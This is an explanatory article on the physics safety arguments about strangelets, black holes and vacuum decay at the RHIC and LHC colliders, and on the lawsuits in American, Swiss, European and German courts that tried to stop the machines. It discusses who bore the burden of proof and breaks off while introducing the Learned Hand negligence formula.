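# Particle-collider safety lawsuits and the burden of proof for catastrophic experiments

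## Why did physicists conclude that RHIC and the LHC could not destroy the Earth?

A particle collider accelerates two beams of subatomic particles in opposite directions and steers them into each other. Each collision briefly concentrates energy in a very small volume, and detectors around the crossing point record the particles that fly out. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island, collided mainly gold nuclei from 2000 to 2026. The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which the European laboratory CERN runs near Geneva, began colliding protons in 2009 and also collides lead nuclei. Between 1999 and 2012, a few critics sued to stop these machines, arguing that they might destroy the Earth. The laboratories responded with safety arguments, which are chains of theory, modelling and calculation meant to show that a disaster will not happen.

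In court, the party with the burden of proof must supply evidence on a disputed question and loses if it doesn't. Outside court, the burden of proof determines whether the laboratory must show that an experiment is safe before it starts or objectors must show that it is dangerous. The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be. Brookhaven and CERN both commissioned safety reviews before start-up, so in practice they accepted the burden outside court, but nobody had set the standard.

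The critics feared three disasters. The most peculiar involves strangelets, which are hypothetical small lumps of matter containing many strange quarks as well as the up and down quarks found in ordinary nuclei. Some theorists have speculated that such matter might be more stable than ordinary nuclei. A positively charged strangelet would gather electrons around it and sit harmlessly in whatever material it landed in, but a negatively charged one would attract a nucleus, absorb it, and capture electrons until its charge turned negative again. It would repeat this process until it had converted everything within reach into strange matter.

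A microscopic black hole, if it lasted, might settle inside the Earth and consume it entirely. Vacuum decay would destroy far more than the Earth. Empty space may not be in its lowest possible energy state, and a violent enough collision might tip a tiny region into a lower one. The change would then spread outwards at the speed of light.

### The 1999 review

In July 1999 *Scientific American* printed a letter about black holes at RHIC from Walter Wagner, who later sued over both RHIC and the LHC. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied, dismissing black holes but bringing up strangelets, which he compared to "ice-9", a fictional substance that freezes an ocean on contact. He called a strangelet disaster "not plausible". According to the legal scholar Eric Johnson in *The Black Hole Case* (2009), Wilczek's reply was meant to calm fears about black holes but set off fears about strangelets.

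Brookhaven's director, John Marburger, asked Wit Busza, Robert Jaffe, Jack Sandweiss and Wilczek himself to review the scenarios. Johnson later criticised this choice of reviewers. The four physicists reported on 28 September 1999 and later published a revised version, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*.

"Review of Speculative 'Disaster Scenarios' at RHIC" covers black holes in half a page. It estimates how strong gravity would be in a RHIC collision, on scales where 1 marks the point at which gravity would matter. Even with generous assumptions, the estimates are no more than 10⁻²² for classical effects and about 10⁻³⁴ for quantum effects. The paper calls values anywhere near 1 "a pipe dream" for the foreseeable future.

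Jaffe and colleagues devoted most of their paper to strangelets, which are small lumps of strange matter. A disaster would require that strange matter be stable in bulk, that lumps small enough for a collision to make also last, that the stable form carry a negative charge, and that a collision actually produce such a lump. They thought each of these unlikely, and production the least likely, because a heavy-ion collision is far too hot for a strangelet to hold together. They compared it to making an ice cube in a furnace. Extrapolating from the rate at which light nuclei form in collisions, they estimated that one dangerous strangelet of a representative size would form per 10⁴⁶ collisions. RHIC would produce about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions over its ten-year lifetime, so the chance of it making one was about 2 × 10⁻³⁵.

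That figure should be read with caution because it applies a model of ordinary nuclei to an object that nobody has observed. The committee conceded that production was hard to model because it was so unlikely, and it declined to say what probability would be acceptable. It based its case primarily on physical theory, with evidence from nature as secondary support.

### The cosmic-ray argument

The evidence from nature comes from cosmic rays, which are particles from space, some with far more energy than any accelerator can supply. According to the cosmic-ray argument, collider collisions are safe because natural collisions of equal or higher energy have long occurred without disaster.

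The cosmic-ray argument begins by matching energies. A cosmic ray usually strikes a target at rest, so most of its energy carries the debris forward and only the rest can make new particles. To equal an LHC collision between two protons of 7 TeV each (a TeV is a trillion electronvolts), a cosmic-ray proton needs about 100,000 TeV. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, the 2008 CERN safety report by Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, estimates that more than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays at or above that energy have struck the Earth. Those collisions are equivalent to about a hundred thousand LHC research programmes.

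If N natural collisions have caused no disaster, the chance of disaster per collision is unlikely to be much above 1/N. Multiplying 1/N by the number of collisions planned gives an upper limit on the risk from the collider.

The comparison with natural collisions works well for vacuum decay, because a bubble of new vacuum would spread whatever the speed of the debris. In 1983 Piet Hut and Martin Rees estimated that about 10⁴⁷ comparable collisions of heavy nuclei had occurred in the part of the past from which an effect travelling at light speed could have reached us. Dividing RHIC's 2 × 10¹¹ collisions by that number gives a ceiling of 2 × 10⁻³⁶ on the probability that RHIC would trigger vacuum decay. If only nuclei as heavy as gold count, the ceiling rises to 2 × 10⁻²⁶. Both figures leave aside the problem that nobody would have survived to record an earlier vacuum decay.

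The danger from a strangelet depends heavily on its speed. When a cosmic ray hits a nucleus at rest, the debris flies on at close to the speed of light, and a strangelet moving that fast would almost certainly break up against other nuclei before it could stop. In a collider, the two beams have equal and opposite momentum, so a strangelet might emerge nearly at rest, survive, and begin to absorb matter. The Earth could therefore have survived cosmic-ray collisions only because any strangelets they produced were moving too fast to do harm.

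Jaffe and colleagues tried to close this gap with the Moon. It has no atmosphere, its surface contains iron, and cosmic rays include iron nuclei, so about 10²⁸ energetic iron-on-iron collisions have occurred there in five billion years. The committee assumed that strangelets would emerge at a range of speeds, so a few of those made on the Moon would move slowly enough to survive. After allowing for a millionfold loss, they put a ceiling of 2 × 10⁻¹¹ on the risk over RHIC's lifetime. But they reached this figure by treating iron as a fair substitute for gold and including collisions at energies well below RHIC's. With gold nuclei at RHIC's own energy, the ceiling rises to 1, which is no limit. If strangelets emerge only at rest relative to the collision as a whole, the Moon's survival gives no information about the risk.

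Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), three theorists at CERN, started from that last possibility in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* They looked for natural collisions that resemble a collider's and found them in space, where two cosmic rays occasionally meet nearly head-on. Slow strangelets from these collisions would drift with the interstellar gas and end up in newly forming stars. A star that turned into strange matter would release more energy than a supernova visibly emits. Astronomers see no more than about five supernovae per thousand years in a typical galaxy, and they would have noticed an extra 50 per cent of an unfamiliar kind. From this, Dar and colleagues derived an upper limit on the probability of disaster of 10⁻¹⁹ per collision, or about two in a billion for each year of running. They described RHIC as safe to run for 500 million years, which was a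 poor choice of words, because at that limit one disaster would be expected over that time.

They also calculated the safety margin for lead collisions at the LHC. Under the same pessimistic assumptions, the margin shrank by a factor of about 53,000, and they advised developing better arguments for the LHC's safety.

The star argument would also fail if strangelets lived longer than a ten-millionth of a second but much less than the millions of years a star takes to form. A strangelet made at RHIC would then have time to stop in matter and grow, while one made in space would decay long before it reached a star. Jaffe and colleagues thought this scenario contrived, and they found the assumption that defeats the Moon argument "bizarre". Still, they admitted that worst-case reasoning left "no totally satisfactory, totally empirical limit" on the danger, and they relied on theory instead.

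The physicist Adrian Kent disagreed with the committee less about strangelets than about the standard of proof. In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, he observed that scientists sensibly ignore a hypothesis with a one per cent chance of being right, because research would otherwise move very slowly. But he argued that when global catastrophe is at stake, even a one-in-a-million chance of error is "far from negligible".

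Some of the evidence missing in 1999 came later, from running RHIC, the machine whose safety had been in question. By 2008, as Ellis and colleagues report, experiments there had measured the particles produced by collisions between gold nuclei and between copper nuclei, which are close to iron. A simple thermal model with a temperature of about 1.6 trillion degrees fitted both sets of abundances. The particles' speeds were spread at least as widely as the Moon argument had assumed, and searches found no strangelets. LHC collisions would be at least as hot and have a lower density of the protons and neutrons that a strangelet needs, so they should be even less likely to produce one.

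### Black holes, from 1999 to 2008

The argument about black holes changed more over time. The 1999 calculation assumed that gravity stays weak down to the smallest distances, but in some theories with extra dimensions of space, it becomes strong at energies of around 1 TeV. In 2001 two pairs of physicists, Savas Dimopoulos with Greg Landsberg and Steven Giddings with Scott Thomas, calculated that in that case the LHC might produce perhaps one black hole every second.

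*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a law article critical of the laboratories, calls the 1999 assurances "substantially mistaken". That criticism is fair to the reasoning, especially the remark about a pipe dream, but less fair to the conclusion about RHIC. RHIC's collisions had an energy of about 0.2 TeV per pair of protons or neutrons, well below what the new theories required.

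CERN's LHC Safety Study Group concluded in 2003 that any black hole the LHC made would vanish almost at once through Hawking radiation, the predicted emission by which a black hole loses mass. This prediction is very widely accepted among physicists, but no experiment has been sensitive enough to confirm it directly. Adam Helfer in 2003, and William Unruh and Ralf Schützhold in 2004, questioned whether existing theory guarantees that black holes radiate.

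CERN then needed an argument that would hold even if black holes did not evaporate. Giddings and Mangano (2008) supplied one in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*. They did not believe in the danger. They quoted Unruh's view of evaporation that "despite the shaky derivation, the effect is almost certainly right", and added that whatever a collision of quarks can create should be able to decay back into similar particles. But they set these arguments aside and asked what a stable black hole would do.

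The survival of the Earth and Sun shows that black holes that kept an electric charge would not be dangerous. Cosmic rays would have been producing them for billions of years, and ordinary electrical forces would have stopped them inside the Earth or, if they were heavier, the Sun. Neutral black holes from cosmic rays would pass straight through both bodies, while a few of those made at the LHC might move slowly enough for the Earth's gravity to hold them. The survival of the Earth and Sun therefore could not rule out danger from neutral black holes, which was the same gap that had appeared in the strangelet argument.

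Giddings and Mangano calculated how fast a trapped black hole would grow. The rate depends heavily on the number of extra dimensions, which sets the distance over which gravity is unusually strong. That distance is much larger with one or two extra dimensions than with many. With many, it is smaller than an atom, and the growing black hole soon pulls in matter by ordinary, very weak gravity. Where they were unsure, they assumed the fastest growth in the Earth and the slowest in a star.

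| Dimensions, including time | Shortest growth time in the Earth | Time to consume a dense star |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (most extreme case) | about 300,000 years | a few thousand years at most (white dwarf) |
| 6 | tens of thousands of years | a few thousand years at most (white dwarf) |
| 7 | 6 to 80 billion years | up to 80 million years (white dwarf) |
| 8 or more | about 100 billion years | about 10 million years (neutron star) |

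The Sun has roughly five billion years left, so a black hole would pose no practical threat if there were seven or more dimensions. On these assumptions, it would be dangerous if there were five or six, and theory alone could not rule out that danger. Giddings and Mangano therefore turned to stars dense enough to stop a fast neutral black hole.

Neutron stars are the densest candidates, but their magnetic fields drain energy from cosmic rays before the rays reach the surface. Giddings and Mangano found two ways around this, one using neutron stars with companion stars and the other using cosmic neutrinos, but these depend on the composition of the highest-energy cosmic rays and on neutrinos that no experiment had then measured. White dwarfs, the burnt-out cores of ordinary stars, pack about the mass of the Sun into the volume of the Earth. To serve as evidence, a white dwarf must be heavy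 enough to stop the black hole, have a magnetic field weak enough to let cosmic rays in, and be old enough that it would already have been destroyed if such black holes were dangerous. Giddings and Mangano listed eight examples, with masses from 0.97 to 1.25 times the Sun's and ages from about 100 million to 2.5 billion years.

The safety argument for the five- and six-dimensional cases relied on these eight stars. Even if all cosmic rays were iron nuclei, the least favourable assumption, such a star would have trapped more than a hundred black holes in 50 million years. It would then have disappeared within a few thousand years. A footnote mentions a conflicting measurement of one star's mass, but the argument does not depend on any single star.

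CERN's 2008 report, which Michelangelo Mangano also co-wrote, adopted this result and concluded that black holes from the LHC "present no conceivable danger". For the Earth to be at risk, extra dimensions would have to exist at the right scale, and black holes would have to lose their charge without evaporating, although the two processes are closely related. The survival of white dwarfs would also need another explanation.

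### Plaga's objection

In *On the potential catastrophic risk from metastable quantum-black holes* (August 2008), the physicist Rainer Plaga accepted the calculations of Giddings and Mangano but disputed their choice of cases. They had considered black holes that evaporate at once and black holes that never evaporate. Plaga used a published model by Roberto Casadio and Benjamin Harms in which small black holes evaporate slowly and radiate more strongly as they grow.

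In his example, a black hole trapped in the Earth reaches a mass of about one kilogram within milliseconds. Its radiation then pushes matter away as fast as gravity draws it in, so it stops growing and gives off about 5 × 10¹⁶ watts, comparable to a large thermonuclear explosion every second. This would be catastrophic on Earth, but inside a white dwarf the extra heat would be about one ten-thousandth of the star's normal heat loss, too little for astronomers to notice. The survival of white dwarfs therefore rules out only disasters that would also destroy a white dwarf.

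Plaga's second objection does not depend on that model. Giddings and Mangano had shown that white dwarfs stop black holes with a mass more than three times the energy scale at which gravity becomes strong. Their approximations are unreliable below that mass, so lighter black holes might interact more weakly than expected and escape from the star.

Giddings and Mangano replied within weeks, in *Comments on claimed risk from metastable black holes* (2008). By Plaga's account, they calculated a power of about a tenth of a microwatt, 10²³ times smaller than his, and said that he had applied a formula for four dimensions to a five-dimensional black hole. They also thought such a large departure from Hawking's result was implausible for black holes of that size. Plaga answered that he had used the Casadio–Harms formula on purpose, and that they had simply recalculated with the standard theory he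 was questioning. He also says they did not reply to his point about the minimum mass.

Casadio and colleagues took up the question themselves in 2009 and argued against catastrophic growth. Plaga accepted their calculation under its assumption that a critical mass in the theory lies below 10,000 kilograms, but his scenario needed a value of at least about 13,000, and he had used 190,000. Casadio's group called values above its limit "physically unreasonable". Plaga replied that, by the group's own formula, experiments still allowed them. His scenario is weak as a forecast because it requires a particular kind of extra dimension, an unorthodox theory of evaporation and a favourable value of an unknown number. But he had found a case that the safety argument omitted, and the published reply did not fully rule it out.

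### The operating record

RHIC ran for about 25 years, until Brookhaven closed it in 2026, without causing a disaster, and the LHC has not caused one either. Plaga had suggested raising the collision energy by about a factor of two at a time and checking the data before each increase. The LHC's energy rose in stages, from 1.2 TeV per beam in 2009 to 3.5 in 2010, 4 in 2012 and 6.5 in 2015, though technical problems, not his advice, caused the slower start.

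A more powerful collider would need new calculations. In *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production*, Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016) did these calculations for a proposed 100 TeV collider, again using white dwarfs and neutron stars, and excluded the production of stable charged black holes.

The LHC's two largest experiments, ATLAS and CMS, have searched for microscopic black holes and found none. They looked mainly for the burst of energetic particles that an evaporating black hole would produce. A stable, neutral black hole would escape the detector and appear only as missing energy. The searches are therefore evidence against theories in which the LHC could make black holes, but they provide little evidence about whether such black holes would evaporate.

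## What happened when opponents sued to stop the colliders?

The opponents wanted an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it. They especially needed a preliminary injunction, which applies until trial, because a trial might come years after the first collisions. But a judge can grant an injunction only if the court has jurisdiction, legal power over the dispute and the parties. Most of the suits failed on points like this before anyone argued about physics.

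### The suits against RHIC

Walter Wagner filed the first suit against RHIC in California in May 1999, shortly before *Scientific American* printed his letter. *Law and the end of the world* (Cartlidge, 2010) reports that the court eventually dismissed it because it had no jurisdiction over events in New York, where Brookhaven is. Wagner sued in New York in 2000, and the court dismissed that case because he was still pursuing the one in California. Neither court ruled on whether RHIC was dangerous. Cartlidge describes the first suit as a response to Brookhaven's safety review, but the review came out four months after the date he gives for the suit.

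### Sancho v. Department of Energy

Wagner tried again in March 2008, when he and Luis Sancho, a Spanish science writer, sued to stop the LHC from operating. They filed in the federal district court in Hawaii, without a lawyer, and named as defendants the US Department of Energy, the National Science Foundation, the Fermilab laboratory near Chicago, and CERN. According to Judge Helen Gillmor's order in *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008), they feared a strangelet, a black hole, and a runaway reaction started by a magnetic monopole, which is a hypothetical particle with only one magnetic pole.

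CERN was the obvious target but the hardest to bring before an American judge. Cuniberti (2008) reports in *Jurisdiction to Prevent the End of the World* that one of the plaintiffs told the *New York Times* that his strategy focused on the American defendants, and that he had added CERN to save money, without knowing whether it would appear. CERN did not appear. When the plaintiffs asked for a default judgment, the Swiss embassy wrote that CERN disputed the court's jurisdiction because of how they had delivered the complaint.

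The case against the American agencies rested on the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires a federal agency to write a detailed environmental impact statement before any "major Federal actions significantly affecting the quality of the human environment". An agency that is unsure whether a project qualifies can do a shorter assessment first, and if that finds no significant effect, it need not write the full statement. Sancho and Wagner argued that the agencies had helped to build the LHC without writing an impact statement. Gillmor had to work out this argument herself, because the complaint did not explain why her court had jurisdiction.

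The plaintiffs also relied on the European precautionary principle, which broadly holds that scientific uncertainty is no reason to delay protection against a serious danger. This was their argument most likely to shift the burden of proof onto the laboratory. Gillmor rejected it at the hearing on 2 September 2008 because the European documents they cited had never become part of US law.

The government gave the court CERN's 2008 safety report. The physicists Sheldon Glashow, Richard Wilson and Frank Wilczek submitted a brief as outside advisers. Wilczek had written the letter that started the fears about strangelets. Gillmor at first rejected the brief because nothing showed that the physicists had been involved in writing it, then accepted it once they supplied sworn statements. She ultimately did not need to assess the physics.

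She dismissed the case on 26 September 2008. The LHC had already broken down by then, after running for only nine days, according to Legal Planet's *Can NEPA save the world?* (2009). Her decision depended on the words "major Federal action". Under earlier cases, when the government joins someone else's project, judges consider how much of the money it provides and how much control it has.

The United States had contributed $531 million to building the LHC, about 9 per cent of a total that the government put at $5.84 billion. In earlier cases, courts had found that shares of 10, 6 and 1.6 per cent were too small. The agencies also planned to help pay for running the machine, including $87 million from the National Science Foundation for the detectors, but Gillmor held that only money already committed could count.

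The evidence on whether the United States controlled the LHC was even more one-sided. Under a 1997 agreement, the United States helped make 38 of the roughly 1,890 superconducting magnets and helped build two of the four detectors. It could attend meetings of CERN's governing council but had no vote and no say in how the LHC was run. The plaintiffs disputed this at the hearing but offered no substantial written evidence.

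That omission mattered because the plaintiffs had to prove the facts that would give the court jurisdiction. Judges often assume that a plaintiff's allegations are true when deciding whether to dismiss a case, but not when those facts are in dispute. Gillmor remarked that the plaintiffs seemed to think filing the suit was enough. The scale of the alleged disaster could not help them, because it did not affect the American share of the funding or the degree of American control.

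Gillmor wrote that the case reflected disagreement among scientists and that this "extremely complex debate is of concern to more than just the physicists." But she added that Congress had not passed NEPA to bring this debate into federal court, and she quoted the Supreme Court's 1983 statement that policy disagreements belong in the political process.

Cuniberti, a specialist in cross-border disputes, found the order disappointing because it left the most interesting question unanswered. Gillmor had ruled only that the one ground the plaintiffs offered did not give a US federal court jurisdiction. She had not considered grounds they had not raised, or whether a state court could hear a case about a machine in Europe that might destroy Hawaii.

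### The appeal

Wagner appealed, and on 24 August 2010, in *Luis Sancho v. US Department of Energy*, three judges of the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal, but on the ground that Wagner lacked standing. The government had made this argument in Hawaii, but Gillmor had not needed to address it. To have standing in a US federal court, a plaintiff must show a concrete injury, caused by the defendant, that the court can remedy. The judges held that Wagner had shown none of these things.

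A future injury can count, but only if there is a "credible threat of harm". The judges said that Wagner had alleged, at most, that experiments at the LHC had "potential adverse consequences", and they said a speculative fear was not an injury. They covered this point in a few sentences and did not discuss the safety reports, or ask whether a threat to everyone on Earth might be credible at a lower probability than a threat to one person's property.

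The judges' other two reasons would have defeated the suit even if the danger had been real. First, CERN owned and ran the LHC, and the United States was only an observer on its council, so a missing American environmental statement would not have caused the Earth's destruction. Second, CERN had never been properly served with the complaint and was not a party to the case, so a ruling for Wagner would not have affected the collider. The decision is non-precedential, so later courts do not have to follow it.

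### What a win would have achieved

NEPA requires an agency to study the effects of its plans, but it does not require the agency to choose the safest one. *The Black Hole Case* points out that a win would only have brought a pause while the agencies prepared their environmental impact statement. Johnson thought opponents might have used the time to build public pressure against the LHC, but politicians would then have made the final decision. The agencies could also have based the statement largely on CERN's own safety report and carried on. Work in Geneva might not even have paused, because the American components were already there and under CERN's control.

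RHIC would have been a more suitable target for a NEPA claim. It belonged to an American national laboratory, so nobody could have argued that the federal government was a minor partner. The dispute would then have been about whether the feared disasters were likely enough to need study.

The Supreme Court has since made that kind of dispute harder for plaintiffs to win. Its 2025 decision in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* concerned a planned railway to carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. A lower court had overturned a federal board's approval of the line, partly because the board had written too little in its environmental statement about the extra drilling and refining that might follow. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling, holding that judges must give agencies substantial deference over which effects to study and in how much detail, and that an agency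 need not study the effects of separate projects. It added that a flaw in the statement does not always justify blocking the project.

The decision did not concern what counts as a major federal action, so it does not affect Gillmor's main reason. It would most affect a suit against a collider built by the US government. If the agency had considered the disaster scenarios and given sensible reasons for dismissing them, a judge would now have little room to demand a deeper study.

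### Zurich and Strasbourg

Opponents in Europe were much closer to the LHC, but CERN had stronger legal protection there. In 2008 a plaintiff named Schröter sued CERN in the Zurich district court. The suit's German title refers to the endangerment of her life. The case failed because CERN's treaty with Switzerland gives it immunity from legal process. Its treaty with France does the same, and both treaties also protect its buildings and documents.

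Governments commonly give international organisations this kind of immunity so that no host country can control them through its courts. In return, CERN must provide another way to settle private disputes. *The Black Hole Case* explains that the Swiss treaty requires only "appropriate methods of settlement", while the French one requires arbitration for disputes that do not involve contracts. By late 2009 no opponent appeared to have asked for arbitration. Johnson doubted that arbitration would help them, since CERN would control its form.

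Another group of critics took a case, which Johnson lists as *Goritschnig v. Austria*, to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg. It had principal signatories from Switzerland, Germany and Austria, according to *Stop CERN Euro Court Action Slips and Slides Forward*, a sympathetic Science 2.0 blog post. The critics asked for interim measures, the court's equivalent of a preliminary injunction. On 29 August 2008, three days after they filed the complaint and less than two weeks before the LHC was due to start, the court refused in a short e-mail that gave no reasons.

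The lack of reasons is unfortunate because this complaint included Rainer Plaga's paper on slowly evaporating black holes, which had appeared that month and was one of the most carefully worked out objections to CERN's case. The e-mail doesn't show whether the court found his argument unconvincing, thought the applicants should have gone elsewhere, or had some other reason.

SWI swissinfo.ch's *Court rejects protest against Big Bang machine* reported that the court, having refused interim measures, still had to decide whether the LHC violated the right to life. A court spokeswoman expected the proceedings to take several years, and the LHC would be running long before they ended. The court could therefore have prevented any disaster from the first collisions only by ordering interim measures.

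### The German cases

A German citizen living in Zurich, apparently the same Schröter who had sued CERN there, sued the German government. Germany is a member of CERN and votes on its council, and she wanted the government to use its influence to limit the LHC's energy to levels that older accelerators had already reached. The administrative court in Cologne refused her an emergency order on 8 September 2008, and the higher administrative court in Münster rejected her appeals that winter. Both courts considered harm too unlikely and found that the government had done what was necessary to assess the risk.

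She then complained to the Federal Constitutional Court in Karlsruhe, relying on Germany's constitutional right to life. That right obliges the state to protect people from danger as well as not to harm them itself. She argued that the government had to act until someone had disproved the warnings by experiment or observation. In the worst case, she said, the Earth had less than five years left.

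The court's decision of 18 February 2010, BVerfG (2010), contains the fullest discussion of the burden of proof in any of these cases. The judges first accepted that the complainant did not have to wait for a full trial, because the LHC would reach the energy she feared before the trial ended, and if she was right, she would then have lost her rights for good.

They also required the state to act on lower probabilities when the possible harm is greater. A disaster "of apocalyptic proportions" must be "practically excluded" according to the current state of science and technology. If experts are discussing a comprehensible way it could happen, or cannot fully rule one out, the authorities must take precautions. If the state is helping to create the risk, it must stop doing so. Citizens have to accept only the uncertainty that remains once reasonable doubts are removed, since nobody can exclude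 every imaginable disaster.

But before the state must meet that standard, a complainant must give a coherent account of how the danger could arise. The court held that this requirement applies even when the alleged danger is the destruction of the Earth. She cannot simply demand that the government disprove her warning. The judges feared that without this requirement, the authorities could not separate warnings worth investigating from mere prophecies, and anyone could stop a research project by inventing a disaster.

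The BVerfG said that a coherent account requires more than general distrust of the laws of physics. A complainant must address the evidence against her claim, argue at an adequate technical level, and avoid relying on assumptions that contradict well-established knowledge. Schröter's case relied on ideas such as "atto-quasars" and "superfluidity", which she herself said nobody had published or even outlined.

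The second of these ideas resembles an argument by Otto Rössler, a German biochemist and prominent critic of the LHC. He told Science 2.0 that neutron stars survive because the superfluid matter inside them lets black holes pass through without friction. Even if he was right about neutron stars, his argument would not have been enough to answer Giddings and Mangano, who had relied mainly on white dwarfs for the most dangerous cases.

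The court distinguished her complaint from its earlier decisions on nuclear power. In those cases, everyone agreed that radioactivity could kill, and the question was whether engineers could contain it. In her case, the two sides disagreed about whether the collider posed any danger at all.

This reasoning is a sensible way to screen out baseless claims, but a layperson can hardly produce original physics, so in practice she needs a specialist to have developed the warning for her. Plaga's objection would have been harder to dismiss as incoherent, because he used a published model and engaged with the opposing calculations, but it might still have failed. The judges also said that courts cannot settle scientific controversies and should check only whether the government has assessed the risk responsibly. A theoretical possibility that most scientists reject does not cast doubt on that assessment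 merely because nobody has disproved it by observation.

The court therefore declined to take up the complaint. *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010) reported that the court found she had not explained coherently how the disaster she feared would happen. The court left open whether Germany has any duty to protect people from dangers created by an international organisation it belongs to.

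The ordinary administrative case continued, and in October 2012 the Münster court ruled against her again. *German woman fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2012) quotes its finding on CERN's safety reports: "Objectively, there is no evidence to doubt the correctness of these safety reports". The court added that she had presented no conclusive evidence. The state justice ministry, in a statement reported in Live Science's *Atom Smasher Won't Create Planet-Eating Black Hole, Court Says*, relied on the 2003 and 2008 reports to say that science ruled out a hazard. Of all the rulings, this came closest to deciding whether the LHC was dangerous. But the court asked whether there was reason to doubt CERN's conclusions, which is an easier test for a laboratory to pass than proving its safety argument from the beginning.

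### Who had to prove what

No judge made a laboratory prove that its collider was safe.

| Court | Who had the burden | Did the court reach the merits? |
|---|---|---|
| California (suit filed 1999) | Wagner, to show jurisdiction | No |
| New York (suit filed 2000) | Not decided, because the California case was still active | No |
| Hawaii (2008) | Sancho and Wagner, to show that US involvement was a major federal action | No |
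| Ninth Circuit (2010) | Wagner, to show a credible threat that the US agencies had caused and the court could remedy | No, but it called his fear speculative |
| Zurich (suit filed 2008) | Not decided, because CERN had immunity | No |
| Strasbourg (2008) | Unknown, because the court gave no reasons | No, at the interim stage |
| German Constitutional Court (2010) | The complainant, to give a coherent account of the danger; only then would the state have to show that disaster was practically excluded | No, but it found no constitutional fault in how the lower court had reviewed the government's risk assessment |
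| Münster (2012) | The plaintiff, to give reasons for doubting CERN's safety reports | In part: it found no reason to doubt the reports |

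## How could a judge rule on a danger that only physicists understand?

Eric Johnson's *The Black Hole Case* explores the decision no court had reached. It imagines that opponents of the LHC have overcome every procedural obstacle and asked a US judge for a preliminary injunction. Johnson thought the judge would have the power to grant it, but that the usual legal tests would not settle whether to do so. He therefore proposed that the judge examine the scientists and institutions behind the safety argument. He considered the odds of disaster slight and took no position on whether the LHC should run.

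### Forbidding a danger before anyone is hurt

Courts readily forbid conduct that breaks a specific law, but no safety code covered colliders. Opponents would have needed a judge to stop the LHC solely because running it was unreasonably dangerous. American judges rarely grant this kind of order, an injunction against negligence. A negligence claim normally requires an injury, so someone who drives carelessly all day without hitting anyone owes nothing. Regulators and the police also deal with most dangers before anyone needs to sue.

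Johnson's best precedent is *Harris Stanley Coal & Land Co. v. Chesapeake & Ohio Railway Co.*, a 1946 decision by the US Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit. A coal company in the mountains of eastern Kentucky was removing the pillars of coal that supported its mine, and a railway company feared this would send a landslide onto its line. The two sides called about the same number of experts. The trial judge refused an injunction because money could pay for damaged track, and because a landslide would hit a train only by an unlikely coincidence. The appeals court reversed. It accepted that a disaster was unlikely, but wrote that a court "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds".

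Taken literally, that principle would forbid railways as well as mines. The case also differs from the LHC's in the same way the German nuclear power cases do. Everyone in the Kentucky case understood how a landslide could kill people, and the doubt was about whether one would happen when people were in its path.

Johnson's other precedents give weaker support. He writes that a federal court blocked a homeless shelter beside a psychiatric hospital because it would endanger patients, but he says in a footnote that the court refused the injunction for lack of proof. In 1892 a New York court refused to stop rock blasting that had already damaged a neighbour's property, though it invited the neighbour to return with better evidence. These cases suggest that judges can act against a danger in advance but expect the plaintiff to prove it.

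The judge would also need jurisdiction over CERN. Johnson argued in 2009 that CERN's immunity did not extend to the United States, and that its dealings in Illinois were enough for someone to sue it there. Illinois courts can hear a case against an outsider that has deliberately conducted activities in the state, as far as the US Constitution allows. To save money, CERN had spread the analysis of LHC data across a worldwide computing network. American sites were due to handle a quarter of the full data flow, with half of that share going to Fermilab, in Illinois.

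Johnson overstated this point by calling it clear-cut. A lawsuit based on such activities must also relate to them, but the opponents feared the collisions near Geneva, not the computing in Illinois. Johnson could reply that CERN would have no reason to produce the collisions without the computing. Even so, an American judge would have struggled to enforce an order against a machine in Switzerland and France.

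### Why the usual tests give no answer

Some US courts have granted preliminary injunctions when a plaintiff raises "serious questions" and the balance of hardship tips sharply in the plaintiff's favour. An injunction against the LHC might idle thousands of people and delay discoveries for years, but refusing one might lead to the Earth's destruction. The plaintiff therefore wins easily on hardship, and the ruling depends on whether the questions about black holes are serious. A judge might have to decide this ten days after the defendant receives notice. Johnson had much longer to study the physics and could follow much of the argument, but he did not feel able to say who was right.

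The plaintiff must also show that irreparable harm is likely without an injunction, a requirement that Johnson's discussion of this test leaves out. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), environmental groups sought to limit the US Navy's use of sonar in training off southern California because it might harm whales and other marine mammals. The lower courts had accepted a "possibility" of irreparable harm, but the Supreme Court held that this standard was too lenient and required likely harm. In the Ninth Circuit, a plaintiff still need only raise serious questions about the legal merits, but must also show that the harm is likely.

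This would probably defeat a suit against the LHC. Even Plaga, the critic who engaged most closely with CERN's physics, claimed only that some risk remained. A plaintiff could argue that exposure to the risk is itself an injury, which is certain once the machine starts. But the Ninth Circuit had little patience with Wagner's fears in *Sancho*, and other judges might react the same way.

Expert witnesses would not necessarily help. Under *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a federal judge must check that scientific evidence is reliable before admitting it. The judge can consider whether the theory is testable, whether other scientists have reviewed it, and whether the field generally accepts it. Johnson argued that these criteria do not work in the black hole case. Plaga's scenario could be confirmed only by a disaster that would also destroy the court, and years of safe operation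 would not prove that the next year would be safe.

Peer review seems to favour CERN, because a respected journal published Giddings and Mangano's paper while Plaga's appeared only online. But other physicists examined Plaga's paper online, and scrutiny matters under *Daubert* because it exposes mistakes. General acceptance favours CERN even more strongly, but Johnson gave it little weight because the lawsuit would challenge the judgment of the same community whose acceptance was supposed to settle the matter.

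His argument about testing goes too far. Nobody can safely test whether the LHC could destroy the Earth, but scientists can test many of the safety argument's premises. Astronomers can remeasure the white dwarfs, and RHIC's data later supported several assumptions about strangelets. A judge could apply *Daubert* to each premise and learn which parts of the argument were weak.

### The price of extinction

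American judges sometimes decide whether someone was negligent by using a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. Under the formula, a person should take a precaution if B < PL, where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of an accident and L is the loss the accident would cause. Johnson treated PL as the expected loss from a risk, which a judge could subtract from an experiment's benefits.

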